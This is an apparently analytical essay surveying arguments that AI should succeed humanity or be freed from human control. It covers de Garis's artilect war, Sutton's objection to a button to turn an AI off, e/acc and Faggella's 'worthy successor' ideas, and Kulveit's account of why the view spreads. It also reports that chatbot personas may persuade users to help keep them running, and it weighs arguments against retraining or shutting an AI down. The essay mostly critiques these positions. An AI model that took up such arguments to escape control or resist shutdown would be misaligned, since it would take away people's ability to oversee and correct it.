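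He thinks the brain needs replacing anyway, because it is small and slow. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research reviewed experiments on memory and found that people never retained more than about 2 bits per second for long. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over 100 years would retain about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold in 1994. A manufactured brain might think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

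By the end of this process people have made themselves into machines, so Minsky sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He answers the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." This is the mildest form of gradual replacement, since many of the people replaced would still be alive to enjoy the result. Minsky both welcomes and urges it, telling readers that it is our job to make sure the long struggle of evolution doesn't end in "meaningless waste".

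But his article gives little reason to free an AI. He seems to expect humans to stay in charge, since he asks how many mind-children we should produce, what they should know and who should decide their attributes, and he warns that we must take care with anything that can reproduce itself.

Minsky also tried out his ideas on several audiences, and was amazed that at least three-quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. He wondered whether people who feel they have little to lose might be dangerous, because someone who doesn't much mind dying might be careless with everybody else's life. They are the opposite of James Miller's dying billionaire, who would free a risky AGI because he badly wants to live.

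The philosopher Eric Dietrich, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss alongside Hugo de Garis, urges succession more plainly than Moravec or Minsky. In *After the Humans Are Gone* (2007), he proposes that people build robots with the best parts of human nature and without the worst, and then let them replace humanity. He doesn't require the robots to be former humans or propose waiting until people become useless.

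### De Garis and the war over building gods

De Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, in Japan, the United States and China, and he thought the work might lead to the worst war in history. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989, he expected brain-like computers with millions or billions of artificial neurons within one or two generations. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, gives each side of the dispute he expected its own chapter. He set out the argument most concisely in a 2008 conference paper with the same title.

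An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine of godlike intelligence. In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates the human brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and up to 10 bits per second per connection. He calculates that if engineers could store a bit on a single atom, a handheld machine could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, which is 10²⁴ times the brain's capacity, and an asteroid-sized machine could process 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ times the brain's capacity. These figures measure raw processing, and he accepts that the machines would also need the principles of intelligence, which he expects neuroscience to supply.

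De Garis predicts that humanity will split into camps over whether to build artilects. The "Cosmists" want to build them, and the "Terrans" want to stop the Cosmists. The "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, much as Minsky imagined. Some Cyborgs hope this would settle the dispute, since everyone could become an artilect, but de Garis thinks Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a machine.

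He gives the Cosmists six arguments:

- Human concerns look pathetic beside a universe with a trillion trillion stars.
- Building artilects could satisfy the religious impulses of people who have no religion.
- Humanity's destiny is to be the "stepping stone" to a higher form of being.
- Curiosity and striving are in our genes, so people will choose to build artilects.
- The artificial-brain industry will be too big to stop.
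- The Chinese and American defence ministries can't afford to let each other get ahead in intelligent robot soldiers.

The military argument applies only if there is a rival, and the industry argument explains why the building will continue, not why someone would want it to. The first four arguments don't depend on competition, so they would still appeal to a Cosmist who ran the only laboratory in the world. Together they cover both the successor view and curiosity.

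In de Garis's scenario, the war builds as household robots get noticeably smarter every year. The argument spreads from technical people to the general public, and political parties form around it. As alarm turns to panic, people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans know they can win only before artilects exist, because the machines would easily defeat them. So they plan to strike first by seizing the world government, which de Garis expects to exist by mid-century, and killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have anticipated this and prepared weapons of their own.

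A Terran could defend the first strike by counting lives. De Garis says Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of people. With a world population of 8 billion, killing 4 million people to remove the danger saves lives on average if the chance that artilects would kill everyone is above 0.05%. If the Cosmists are ready and the war kills 2 billion, the chance has to be above 25%, even if the Terrans win. The Terran case therefore depends heavily on surprise, and de Garis thinks the Terrans won't have it.

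De Garis's estimate of billions of deaths extrapolates from three past wars: the Napoleonic Wars, with 1 million deaths, the First World War, with 20 million, and the Second, with 50 to 100 million. Three wars are a weak basis for a forecast, especially since he chose them for their enormous size. He had described a less bloody outcome earlier, in a 1997 *Wired* interview. According to Finney's summary, he described the Cosmists escaping from an earth that the Terrans dominated.

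De Garis has some evidence that people would take the Cosmist side. At the end of his talks he usually asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe us out. Usually between 40% and 60% said yes. That is a strikingly large share for a question that mentions extinction, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, and raising a hand didn't commit them to anything. Someone who thought the risk was tiny could also vote yes without wanting AI to replace anybody.

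He admits he is "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war. In 2000 he said he was glad to be living at that time, because he would die peacefully in his bed, but that he feared for his grandchildren. Yet at the time of the 2008 paper he was directing a four-year project to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules. In an interview he said that he and Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI nanny, have essentially the same vision of humanity as a stepping stone. He said he doesn't share Goertzel's hope that the change will be peaceful.

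De Garis predicts the conflict, half welcomes the artilects and works towards building them, but he does not tell his readers to join the Cosmists. The Cosmists urge succession and accept the risk that it will happen by force. But they are a group he predicts, and the paper does not name any real Cosmists.

### Page and Sutton

The best-known person said to have wanted AI to succeed humanity is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page argue with Elon Musk about AI at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. When Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that AI wouldn't destroy everything people care about, Page accused him of being "speciesist", meaning that Musk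 treated some minds as inferior merely because they ran on silicon.

If Tegmark's account is right, Page was giving a reason to release AI that had nothing to do with rivals. Musk has told much the same story, but he is a less neutral witness because he offers it as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Neither version comes from Page, and it is hard to know how much weight to give a remark from a late-night argument between friends.

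Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for succession and embrace it instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession inevitable and encouraged people to think positively about it, but allowed that the successors might be augmented humans as well as AIs.

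Sutton was blunter with the writer David A. Price. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts Price's essay, in which Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether you would want a button to turn your child off if they did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

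Sutton's remark about the button matters most for release, because he objects to the means of stopping an AI. He is close to a real example of the parental designer Sotala imagined. In another remark that Kulveit quotes, Sutton says that we guide and teach our children but ultimately "they grow into their own beings". Somebody who took this seriously might build an AI without controls, and so never have to free it.

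His answer about extinction places him near the far end of the scale, but accepting that outcome isn't the same as wanting it. Press coverage has blurred this difference. Landymore's article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, identifies Price's essay as a piece for the *Wall Street Journal*. Despite its title, the article claims only that some industry figures are "pretty okay with" humans being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. That is alarming, but it isn't the hope the title describes, and Sutton hadn't kept his view secret.

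### Accelerationists and worthy successors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online and whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos". In a passage of his founding notes that Kulveit reproduces, Verdon claims that the laws of thermodynamics favour futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. He says one goal of e/acc is to help speed up this process.

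Verdon urges people to act, but in this passage he doesn't say what should happen to humans. A reader could take it as a case for replacing them with something that uses more energy, or as a case for building many power stations. Other people who want faster progress reject succession outright. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a line from his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that Kulveit also quotes, insists that people "will always be the masters of technology". Kulveit treats the manifesto as source material for successionism because it celebrates conquest and strength, although Andreessen's line, read literally, is a promise that succession won't happen.

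Kulveit's other example from this camp is an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. That argument depends on there being others who would start it, so it belongs with competitive delegation, whatever the three think about AI succeeding humanity.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, openly uses the language of succession. In the notes to his episode with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Faggella says that his "Worthy Successor" series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life.

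In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the subject at a mansion in San Francisco. Kylie Robison reported for *Wired* that he told the guests that humanity has a responsibility to design its successor, and that the successor must be conscious and have "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to evolve and generate new kinds of experience.

Faggella urges succession more explicitly than the other present-day figures, but his criteria also give his followers a reason to wait. A brilliant AI that felt nothing would not meet them, and anyone who accepts them should keep that AI under control. Faggella told Robison that his group, if anything, favoured slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction. The danger is that someone who shares his goal will decide too early that an AI meets the criteria.

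Faggella's guests don't all agree with him. He titled the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's episode "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'", which could describe a world with plenty of humans in it. The title of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's episode refers to AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". Judging by these titles, both guests seem closer to favoring coexistence than replacement, so a list of people who have appeared in the series would be a poor guide to who wants AI to take over.

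The journalist Jasmine Sun has been documenting why AI researchers build a technology that some of them fear. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 4 June 2026, Sun described a man in the industry who was tired of hearing people worry about what would happen to humans after AGI. He was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be "running the show". By Qureshi's account, "the monkeys" meant humans, and the man thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did.

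Sun doesn't think this belief is common in the AI laboratories, though she thinks it makes progress on policy and the conversation about safety very hard. Her impression is some evidence, because she has talked to a lot of these people, but someone who wanted AI to replace humanity might not mention it to a reporter.

### Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads

Kulveit thinks the successor view will become more popular, for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. He starts with the people who build AI. Most of them know the basic argument that we might not stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours, and they are working to create such minds anyway. This is uncomfortable because almost everybody wants to see themselves as the hero.

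Other discomforts add to it. It is sad to think that human skill and achievement might stop mattering, and dreadful to think about extinction. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better. The successor view has an advantage over competing ideas because it relieves all of this at once, by letting AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

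According to Kulveit, the view that AI should succeed humanity combines ideas that people already find appealing. Contempt for humans makes their loss seem less tragic, and guilt about how we treat animals can make it seem fair. The word "speciesist", which Page reportedly called Musk, is persuasive because it recalls the fight against racism. Comparing AIs to children makes it sound natural for them to inherit the world, and talk of inevitability makes humanity's defeat seem fated.

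Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread these ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user may persuade that user to help keep it going, while AI companies work against this by training their models to seem harmless. He expects the result to be softer talk of partnership and AI rights, which is closer to coexistence than to replacement.

Successionists could reply that a comforting belief can still be true, and Kulveit agrees that his account doesn't settle whether successionism is true. He thinks it is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately.

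Successionists could also say that their opponents have comforting beliefs, such as that humans are irreplaceable. And AI builders who want relief can get it more easily by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first. Kulveit mentions both of these options and says that successionism is a less common solution. So his theory explains why people want some comforting story, but it doesn't do much to explain why a particular person picks successionism.

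The dates also fit poorly with Kulveit's account. He expects the pressure to be strongest close to the arrival of AGI and among people close to its development. But Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 and de Garis wrote about artilects in 1989, when the best robots still struggled to match an insect. De Garis also doesn't seem to have found the idea very comforting, since he thought artilects would probably kill his grandchildren. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not who invented it, and that old books are the sort of material he says people reuse.

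He offers no survey or experiment, so his explanation is plausible but untested. A survey could test it by asking AI developers, and equally well-informed people outside the industry, what they think of succession. If the developers were much keener, that would support him, although people who already like the idea of successors may be more likely to become developers.

If Kulveit is right, winning the argument against succession wouldn't be enough to stop the view from spreading, because the discomfort that makes it attractive would remain. So he spends most of his essay describing how the view spreads and leaves his objections to an appendix. He hopes that someone who feels drawn to a theory that makes them the hero will notice this and stop to think.

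## Arguments for letting AI replace humanity, and the replies

Kulveit's theory explains why people might want the successor view to be true, but doesn't settle whether it is. Supporters' four main arguments start from the size of the universe, human cruelty, the better lives that artificial beings could have, and a comparison between preferring humans and preferring one's own race.

Even if a world of AIs would be better than a world of humans, it could still be wrong for anyone to bring it about. That possibility matters most for someone who controls an AI and is thinking of releasing it.

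### The size of the universe

As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise de Garis, the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, and since AGIs would be more intelligent than people in every way, it would be better if they replaced us. With the hidden step written out, the argument is:

1. On a cosmic scale, it doesn't matter whether one species on one planet survives.
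2. AGIs would be far more intelligent than humans.
3. The more intelligent a being is, the more it matters.
4. So it would be better for AGIs to replace humans.

The first premise is also awkward for de Garis's own side. The first AGIs would live on one planet too, so on that scale their survival wouldn't matter either. He could answer that they would spread to other stars, but that only increases the amount of something good, and he would still have to explain what is good about it.

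On the philosopher Guy Kahane's account, a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of the domain it belongs to, regardless of its size. Lavazza and Vilaça find this account plausible. If *E* is the value of life on Earth and *R* is the value of everything else in the universe, Earth's share is *E* ÷ (*E* + *R*). Empty stars add nothing to *R*, so if nobody else is out there, *R* is zero and Earth's share is 100%, however many stars there are.

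Nobody knows whether *R* is zero. If there were a million other planets like ours, Earth's share of the total would be about a millionth, but losing that share can still be a large loss. An earthquake that kills everyone in a town is just as bad for them whether their country has ten towns or ten thousand.

Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the third premise equates intelligence with value. Drawing on Bostrom, they describe two ways a highly intelligent civilisation might lack what we value. Its members might not be conscious, or they might have lost most of the things people value for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, food, friendship and parenting. People value these things because of dispositions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but perhaps few or none of those dispositions would help in a future civilisation.

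For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of AI that copy themselves. One spends everything it earns on making copies and doubles in number every year. The other spends a tenth of its income on music and jokes, so it grows by only 90% a year. The second kind's share of the population falls from half to about 7% after 50 years and about 0.6% after 100, even though nobody attacks it or decides that music is bad.

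A defender can reply that play and friendship helped our ancestors and might help AIs too. Some of these traits probably would, since AIs that work together may need something like trust. The defender could also try to prevent the competition, perhaps by having a single AI control how the others use their resources. But that AI would need the right goals from the beginning, which is the same difficulty Goertzel faced with the AI nanny.

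So the size of the universe gives us little reason to want successors until someone has shown that their lives would be worth having.

### Human cruelty

Dietrich, in *After the Humans are Gone*, argues that the best thing that could happen to humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then die out. His argument is:

1. Humans do terrible harm to other species and to each other.
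2. Much of the harm people do to each other comes from evolved dispositions that teaching can't remove.
3. People could build machines that have the good parts of human nature without the bad ones.
4. So people should build the machines and then bring about their own extinction.

Dietrich supports the first premise with the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half of all species will be extinct in 100 years if people go on destroying the biosphere at the same rate. He supports the second with evolutionary psychology. He says the best predictor of whether someone will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather. When a male langur monkey takes over a troop, he kills the previous male's infants, and Dietrich thinks humans have inherited the same tendency.

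Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, adds a theory of how people become moral. A child learns that other people have hopes and pains like his own, and concludes that since he matters, they matter too. Dietrich calls this the "Copernican turn", because the child learns he is not the centre of the universe. He thinks people have a duty to get better at making this turn, but he argues that evolution has left them "morally bounded", so they can't get much further. Machines without our past, he argues, would complete the turn at once, and would know that slavery was wrong as soon as they considered it.

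Slavery is a strange example for Dietrich to choose because, as he points out, whole societies thought it perfectly decent 150 years ago, and now it is illegal in every country. Human genes can't have changed much in that time, so laws and teaching must have caused most of the change. Dietrich answers that people still practise slavery widely and that moral growth is very slow. Both are true, but slow progress is not evidence that humans have reached their limit.

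The last step, that people should then disappear, is weaker still. Dietrich says that if the machines turn out to be as good as he hopes, they wouldn't kill us. They could presumably also stop people from burning down forests and beating children, as a good police force would, and everyone could go on living. Dietrich thinks that by then our existence would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". But if the machines can prevent the harm, our existence would be at worst pointless, and we don't usually think people should disappear because somebody else does their job better.

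Sotala and Yampolskiy give a similar reply. They agree that humanity has a lot to improve and that our descendants may hardly resemble us, but they think much about today's humans is valuable and that we should be able to preserve it without present humans dying. This is a good answer to anyone who would let AIs kill people, but it doesn't address those who would let humanity end by living out their lives and having no children. Dietrich doesn't say how he wants humanity to end.

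Dietrich spends much of the 2007 article on a different objection, that such morally good machines would be dull. To keep them from drawing unfair distinctions between beings, their makers would give them a purely scientific picture of the world. The machines would never have believed that thunder was Thor's hammer, so they might feel no awe and make no art or profound science. Dietrich replies that philosophy would keep them from being dull. They would find consciousness as baffling as we do, and they would work on the same philosophical questions that we share with Aristotle.

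This reply assumes that the machines have an inner life. Dietrich thinks they would get consciousness "for free". He reasons that humans are machines with human-level intelligence and are conscious, so it is virtually certain that any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious too. But the same reasoning would imply that aeroplanes have feathers, because birds are flying machines and have feathers.

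### Better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes a more careful case. It doesn't depend on humans being wicked, only on their lives being worse than they could be:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our vices and frailties.
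3. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans do.
4. If people can make future generations much better off at a "comparatively low" cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller calls the fourth premise the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it by comparison with climate change. Many people would agree that it is wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain to ourselves. But a decision that big affects who meets whom and which children they have. The people in the hotter world would never have existed otherwise, so if their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. If wrecking the climate is still wrong, that seems to be because it leads to a future with less well-being, whoever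 the people are. Shiller argues that we then have the same kind of reason to choose a future with more well-being.

Suppose well-being averages 40 in a hot world, 60 in a cooler one, and 90 in a world of artificial beings. It is wrong to choose the hot world over the cooler one, even though nobody in the hot world is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Choosing the cooler world over the world of artificial beings seems to be the same mistake.

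Perhaps we owe future people a decent life but nothing better, in which case the two choices differ morally. If a decent life scores 50, the hot world falls short and the cooler one doesn't, so wrecking the climate is wrong and having human children is fine. Shiller doesn't discuss this view, though he does consider the more extreme one that we owe future generations very little. He could reply that disease, ageing and cruelty leave many human lives below any reasonable standard. That is true, but it is at least as good a reason to help those people as to replace them.

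Shiller doubts that helping humans would be enough, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to repair, and even healthy humans need a lot of food and land. To people who say that our imperfections give life its depth, he answers that designers could build in exactly the right ones. We also don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later.

Shiller is less convincing about diversity. He says that if humans add something valuable to the variety of the world, we could keep "a token number" of them in small communities. But then humanity has not died out, and he is defending a world where AIs coexist with a much smaller human population.

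He also rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. Each generation could instead be much smaller than the one before until humanity died out, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says only that this would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and leaves open whether we are obliged to do it.

These limits protect living people, but they may not follow from the principle. Suppose a "comparatively low" cost means one that is low compared with the gain. Let *c* be the cost to people alive now, *g* the gain to each later generation, and *n* the number of later generations. The cost is then low whenever *c* is much smaller than *n* × *g*. Shiller stresses that every later generation would gain, so with a long enough future, *n* × *g* becomes larger than any *c*, including the cost of killing everybody. Shiller avoids this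 conclusion by insisting that humans must be able to die out in relative comfort, but someone who adopted the principle without the limits would lack that safeguard.

In Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson rates possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gives a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gives a 5 to one in which they reach the age of "ems", emulations of human brains running on computers, and lowers that only to 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. The 0.1 points lost through their extinction are a thirtieth of the 3 points gained by reaching the age of ems. The blogger who asked the questions replies that Hanson would in practice be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows.

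Hanson was rating outcomes, not recommending that anyone cause them. A surgeon who cut up one healthy man to save five patients might produce a better outcome overall, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. The man has a claim not to be killed, and the patients' greater need doesn't cancel it. Living people have the same claim against anyone who wants to make room for better beings. Strict utilitarians deny that such claims matter in themselves, so they would have to object to a forced replacement on other grounds, for example that it would probably go wrong.

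### Preferring humans

The argument from bias is the one that Page reportedly used against Musk, and Shiller ends his article with a version of it:

1. It is unjust to give somebody's interests less weight because of their race or sex.
2. A being's species, or the material it is made of, is just as irrelevant.
3. So it is unjust to prefer a human future to an artificial one merely because it is human.

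This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans matter just because they are human. But people can value humanity for other reasons. Lavazza and Vilaça think humans are valuable because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and an AI might be all of those things too.

The argument also doesn't justify replacing humanity. People who oppose racism want everyone's interests to count equally, but they don't conclude that the favoured race should die out. If humans and conscious AIs counted equally, neither would be entitled to replace the other, and existing humans would keep their moral claims.

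A defender can reply that sometimes no human has anything to lose. If everyone had already decided not to have children, and the only choice left was whether to leave the planet to conscious machines or to nobody, objecting to the machines because they weren't human would look like prejudice. That seems right, but the situation is very unusual.

Anyone who accepts the argument from bias will find it hard to also accept the argument from the size of the universe. If we shouldn't rank beings by species, it is hard to see why we should rank them by intelligence. Anyone who ranks them by intelligence has to explain why clever people don't matter more than everyone else.

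Prejudice also requires someone to be prejudiced against. A hospital isn't being unfair to its scanners when it values its patients more.

### Successors that feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça are unusual because they defend successors that probably wouldn't be conscious. They imagine humanoid robots that each learn a particular person's posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who learns to imitate a sick girl in case the girl dies. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they explain that they mean giving an AI system typical human dispositions and a large store of knowledge, not uploading anybody's mind.

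They think such robots would preserve part of the value of humanity, even if the robots had no experiences. The robots could treat each other well, whatever their motives. They could also try to restart life from chemical components and steer evolution towards beings like us.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that unconscious robots would preserve much of value. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did. We might become superb pianists or finish a great novel, but no conscious being would hear or read the result. He sees just as little value in a world full of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, making unprecedented advances in every field with nobody there to notice.

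Erler also thinks Lavazza and Vilaça are too quick to plan for extinction when they could be trying to prevent it. They suggested that a network of successors might hold off a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that anyone who could build such a network would already have solved AI safety, and could expect the same network to save humans.

In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply that the robots are an insurance policy, and that people can work on preventing extinction at the same time. They reject the idea, close to what Dietrich proposes, that we should create successors to speed up our extinction because we are imperfect. They say much less about the sleepwalker, repeating that the robots could help create new conscious life and suggesting hybrids that include lab-grown human brain tissue.

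This reply doesn't refute Erler's point about experience. If the robots are valuable because they might bring back conscious life, then conscious life is what matters. Unconscious caretakers might still work as an insurance policy, since they would only have to be better than nothing on a dead planet.

People who want to replace humans who are alive and well have to show much more. Let *H* be the value of a human future, *S* the value of an artificial one if the successors are conscious, and *p* the probability that they are. If unconscious successors are worth nothing, replacement is better on average only when *p* × *S* is greater than *H*. If *p* is 10%, the artificial future has to be more than ten times as good as the human one. A defender may well believe it would be a thousand times as good, but then replacement would look better even if *p* were only 0.2%, and the whole case would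 depend on a guess about the value of a kind of life nobody has ever lived.

### A childless generation and a laboratory

Two imaginary cases help show what each argument supports. In the first, everyone in a generation freely decides not to have children, and they leave the world to machines they know to be conscious, kind and happy. In the second, a laboratory builds the same machines, decides it would be best for them to replace humanity, and secretly makes everyone infertile. Nobody dies early in either case, and the world afterwards is identical.

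If greater minds matter more and one species on one planet hardly matters, it makes no difference who decides to replace humanity. The argument from the size of the universe therefore supports the laboratory's decision as much as the childless generation's. It would even support a laboratory that killed everyone, as long as greater minds took their place.

Shiller's argument, with the limits he places on it, supports the childless generation but not the laboratory, because the laboratory forces extinction on people and takes away their choice to have children. Without those limits, the laboratory could argue that endless generations of happy machines outweigh one generation's disappointment.

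Dietrich doesn't mention consent in his conclusion, but his account of morality makes it hard for him to defend the laboratory. Someone who has made the Copernican turn knows that other people's hopes matter as much as his own, and many people hope for children. Secretly sterilising them all would be one of the cruellest things anyone had ever done, and Dietrich wanted humans replaced because they are cruel.

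The argument from bias gives no one a reason to stop having children, but the childless generation can use it to answer anyone who objects to their heirs for being machines. The laboratory can't defend itself with the same argument, because it disregards the wishes of 8 billion people.

The free choice is also nearly impossible in practice. If 99% of 8 billion people decided to have no children, 80 million people would remain. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be 8 billion humans again in about 460 years. Supporters of succession would have to either accept humans and machines living side by side or overrule the people who chose to have children, as the laboratory did.

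Even if a whole generation agreed to let AI replace humanity, it would have a reason to keep control of the AI while some of its members were still young enough to change their minds and have children.

### Whether an AI built now would qualify

In both examples, the machines are conscious, kind and happy by assumption. A real laboratory could use only the machines it knew how to build, and those might not have these traits.

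In their original article, Lavazza and Vilaça judged that building conscious successors who could create a better society than ours was "totally unattainable" with present technology. They also describe a test for machine consciousness based partly on how an AI handles ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences. They think advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented them. Passing would be little evidence that the models are conscious, since they learn from human writing, which often discusses such ideas.

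We can't assume that AI would be kind, either. Language models learn from what people have written, including lies, threats and insults, so they can pick up human vices without having evolved. This weakens Dietrich's argument that machines would be free of our cruelty because they wouldn't share our evolutionary past. Shiller assumed that designers would be able to choose their creations' traits, whereas developers now train AI systems towards good behaviour and then have to test how far the training worked.

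Erler sees little reason to expect an AI designed solely as an effective tool to have the qualities of a worthy successor. He has in mind a system that pursues its assigned goal in a way people never wanted, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Shiller's argument requires an AI with a better life than ours, but companies build today's AI mainly to do useful work, which is a very different design goal.

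The argument from the size of the universe requires only that AI be intelligent, which is the quality present-day AI most plausibly has. Somebody who believed that argument might be willing to release an AI fairly soon. But anyone persuaded by Dietrich or Shiller should wait, because they don't yet have good evidence that an AI would be kinder than people or have a better life.

People who want AI to replace humanity might reply that the first AI needn't be a worthy successor itself, as long as it goes on to build one. But that would leave the choice of humanity's successor to a system that nobody has shown to be conscious or kind. And if its descendants competed with each other, the ones that spent their time on music and jokes would probably die out first.

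## The claim that AI has a right to be free

Somebody who rejects every argument for replacing humanity might still want to free an AI for the AI's own sake, because they think it is wrong to keep it captive. Sotala gave this motive two sentences in 2016, and other writers have since developed it in much more detail. "AI rights" can mean three different things:

- **Welfare:** if an AI can suffer, its suffering counts, and people shouldn't cause it without a good reason.
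- **Legal rights:** an AI should be able to own property, make contracts and sue.
- **Freedom:** an AI should be free of human control, so that nobody may retrain it, shut it down or tell it what to do.

Only the belief that AI has a right to be free gives anyone a direct reason to release one. People can support protecting AI from cruelty, or giving it legal rights, without believing it should be free. A farmer who obeys every law against cruelty still owns his cows. Companies can own property and sue people, although nobody thinks a company feels pain, and governments can still dissolve them.

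To get from welfare to freedom, one has to add several steps:

1. The AI has experiences that can go well or badly for it.
2. Its life goes worse under human control than it would without it.
3. Treating the AI better, while keeping control of it, wouldn't be enough.
4. What the AI gains from freedom outweighs the danger to everyone else.
5. So people should free it.

The claim that AI has a right to be free depends partly on whether captivity harms it. A captive orca suffers in a tank partly because orcas evolved to swim long distances. A language model has no such evolved need, and it may or may not mind working for people.

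The third step looks doubtful as long as less drastic remedies remain. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep its publicly released models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic took both measures in case its models have welfare, and it kept full control of the models. The promise also weakens one motive for a rescue, since an employee who thinks retiring a model kills it has less to fear if the company can switch it on again.

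### The moral case

The usual starting point is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and whether they were born or built. A faithful digital copy of a human mind would therefore have the same claim to freedom as the human.

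That is hard to deny, but no laboratory has such a copy to release. A chatbot functions very differently from a person, and nobody knows whether it experiences anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle covers only how to treat an exact equal, so it doesn't settle what we owe to a mind that resembles ours in some ways but not others.

David Gunkel, whom Sotala cited, doubts that we should begin by asking what goes on inside the machine. In *The Machine Question* (2012) he points out that nobody can observe another mind directly, and suggests that people work out what they owe to others by meeting and responding to them. This approach would suit the parental designer Sotala imagined. However, a relationship can create duties without creating a duty to set the other party free, as when people who love their dog keep it on a lead near a busy road.

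Matthew Barnett makes a utilitarian case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. A preference utilitarian thinks we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, whoever has them. Barnett argues that if AIs that plan and act for themselves are about as sophisticated as people, it seems arbitrary to put human preferences first. The argument depends on AIs wanting things, which is easier to establish than whether they feel pain.

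But a preference utilitarian has to count everybody's preferences, including those of 8 billion people who might not want to share the world with an unpredictable AI. Barnett's principle supports freeing an AI only if the results would be good overall, and most of his essay is about why they might be.

An AI might also not want freedom. In *AI rights will divide us*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola considers AIs that only want to do the tasks people give them and wouldn't mind being turned off or having their memory wiped. Such an AI might be sentient and deserve kindness, but releasing it wouldn't benefit it.

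Caviola expects some people to find these AIs immoral anyway. He asks us to imagine genetically engineering a group of humans to want to be our slaves, and says this would feel wrong even if they were happy. He is right, but the wrong seems to lie in making them that way. Forcing a contented servant to leave doesn't undo that wrong, so anyone disturbed by willing servants has a better reason to stop companies from building them than to release one.

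### Rights as a way to avoid war

The best-developed argument for AI rights is that they would make people safer, whether or not AIs have moral status. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue on these grounds that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. They treat the relationship between humans and AIs as a problem in game theory.

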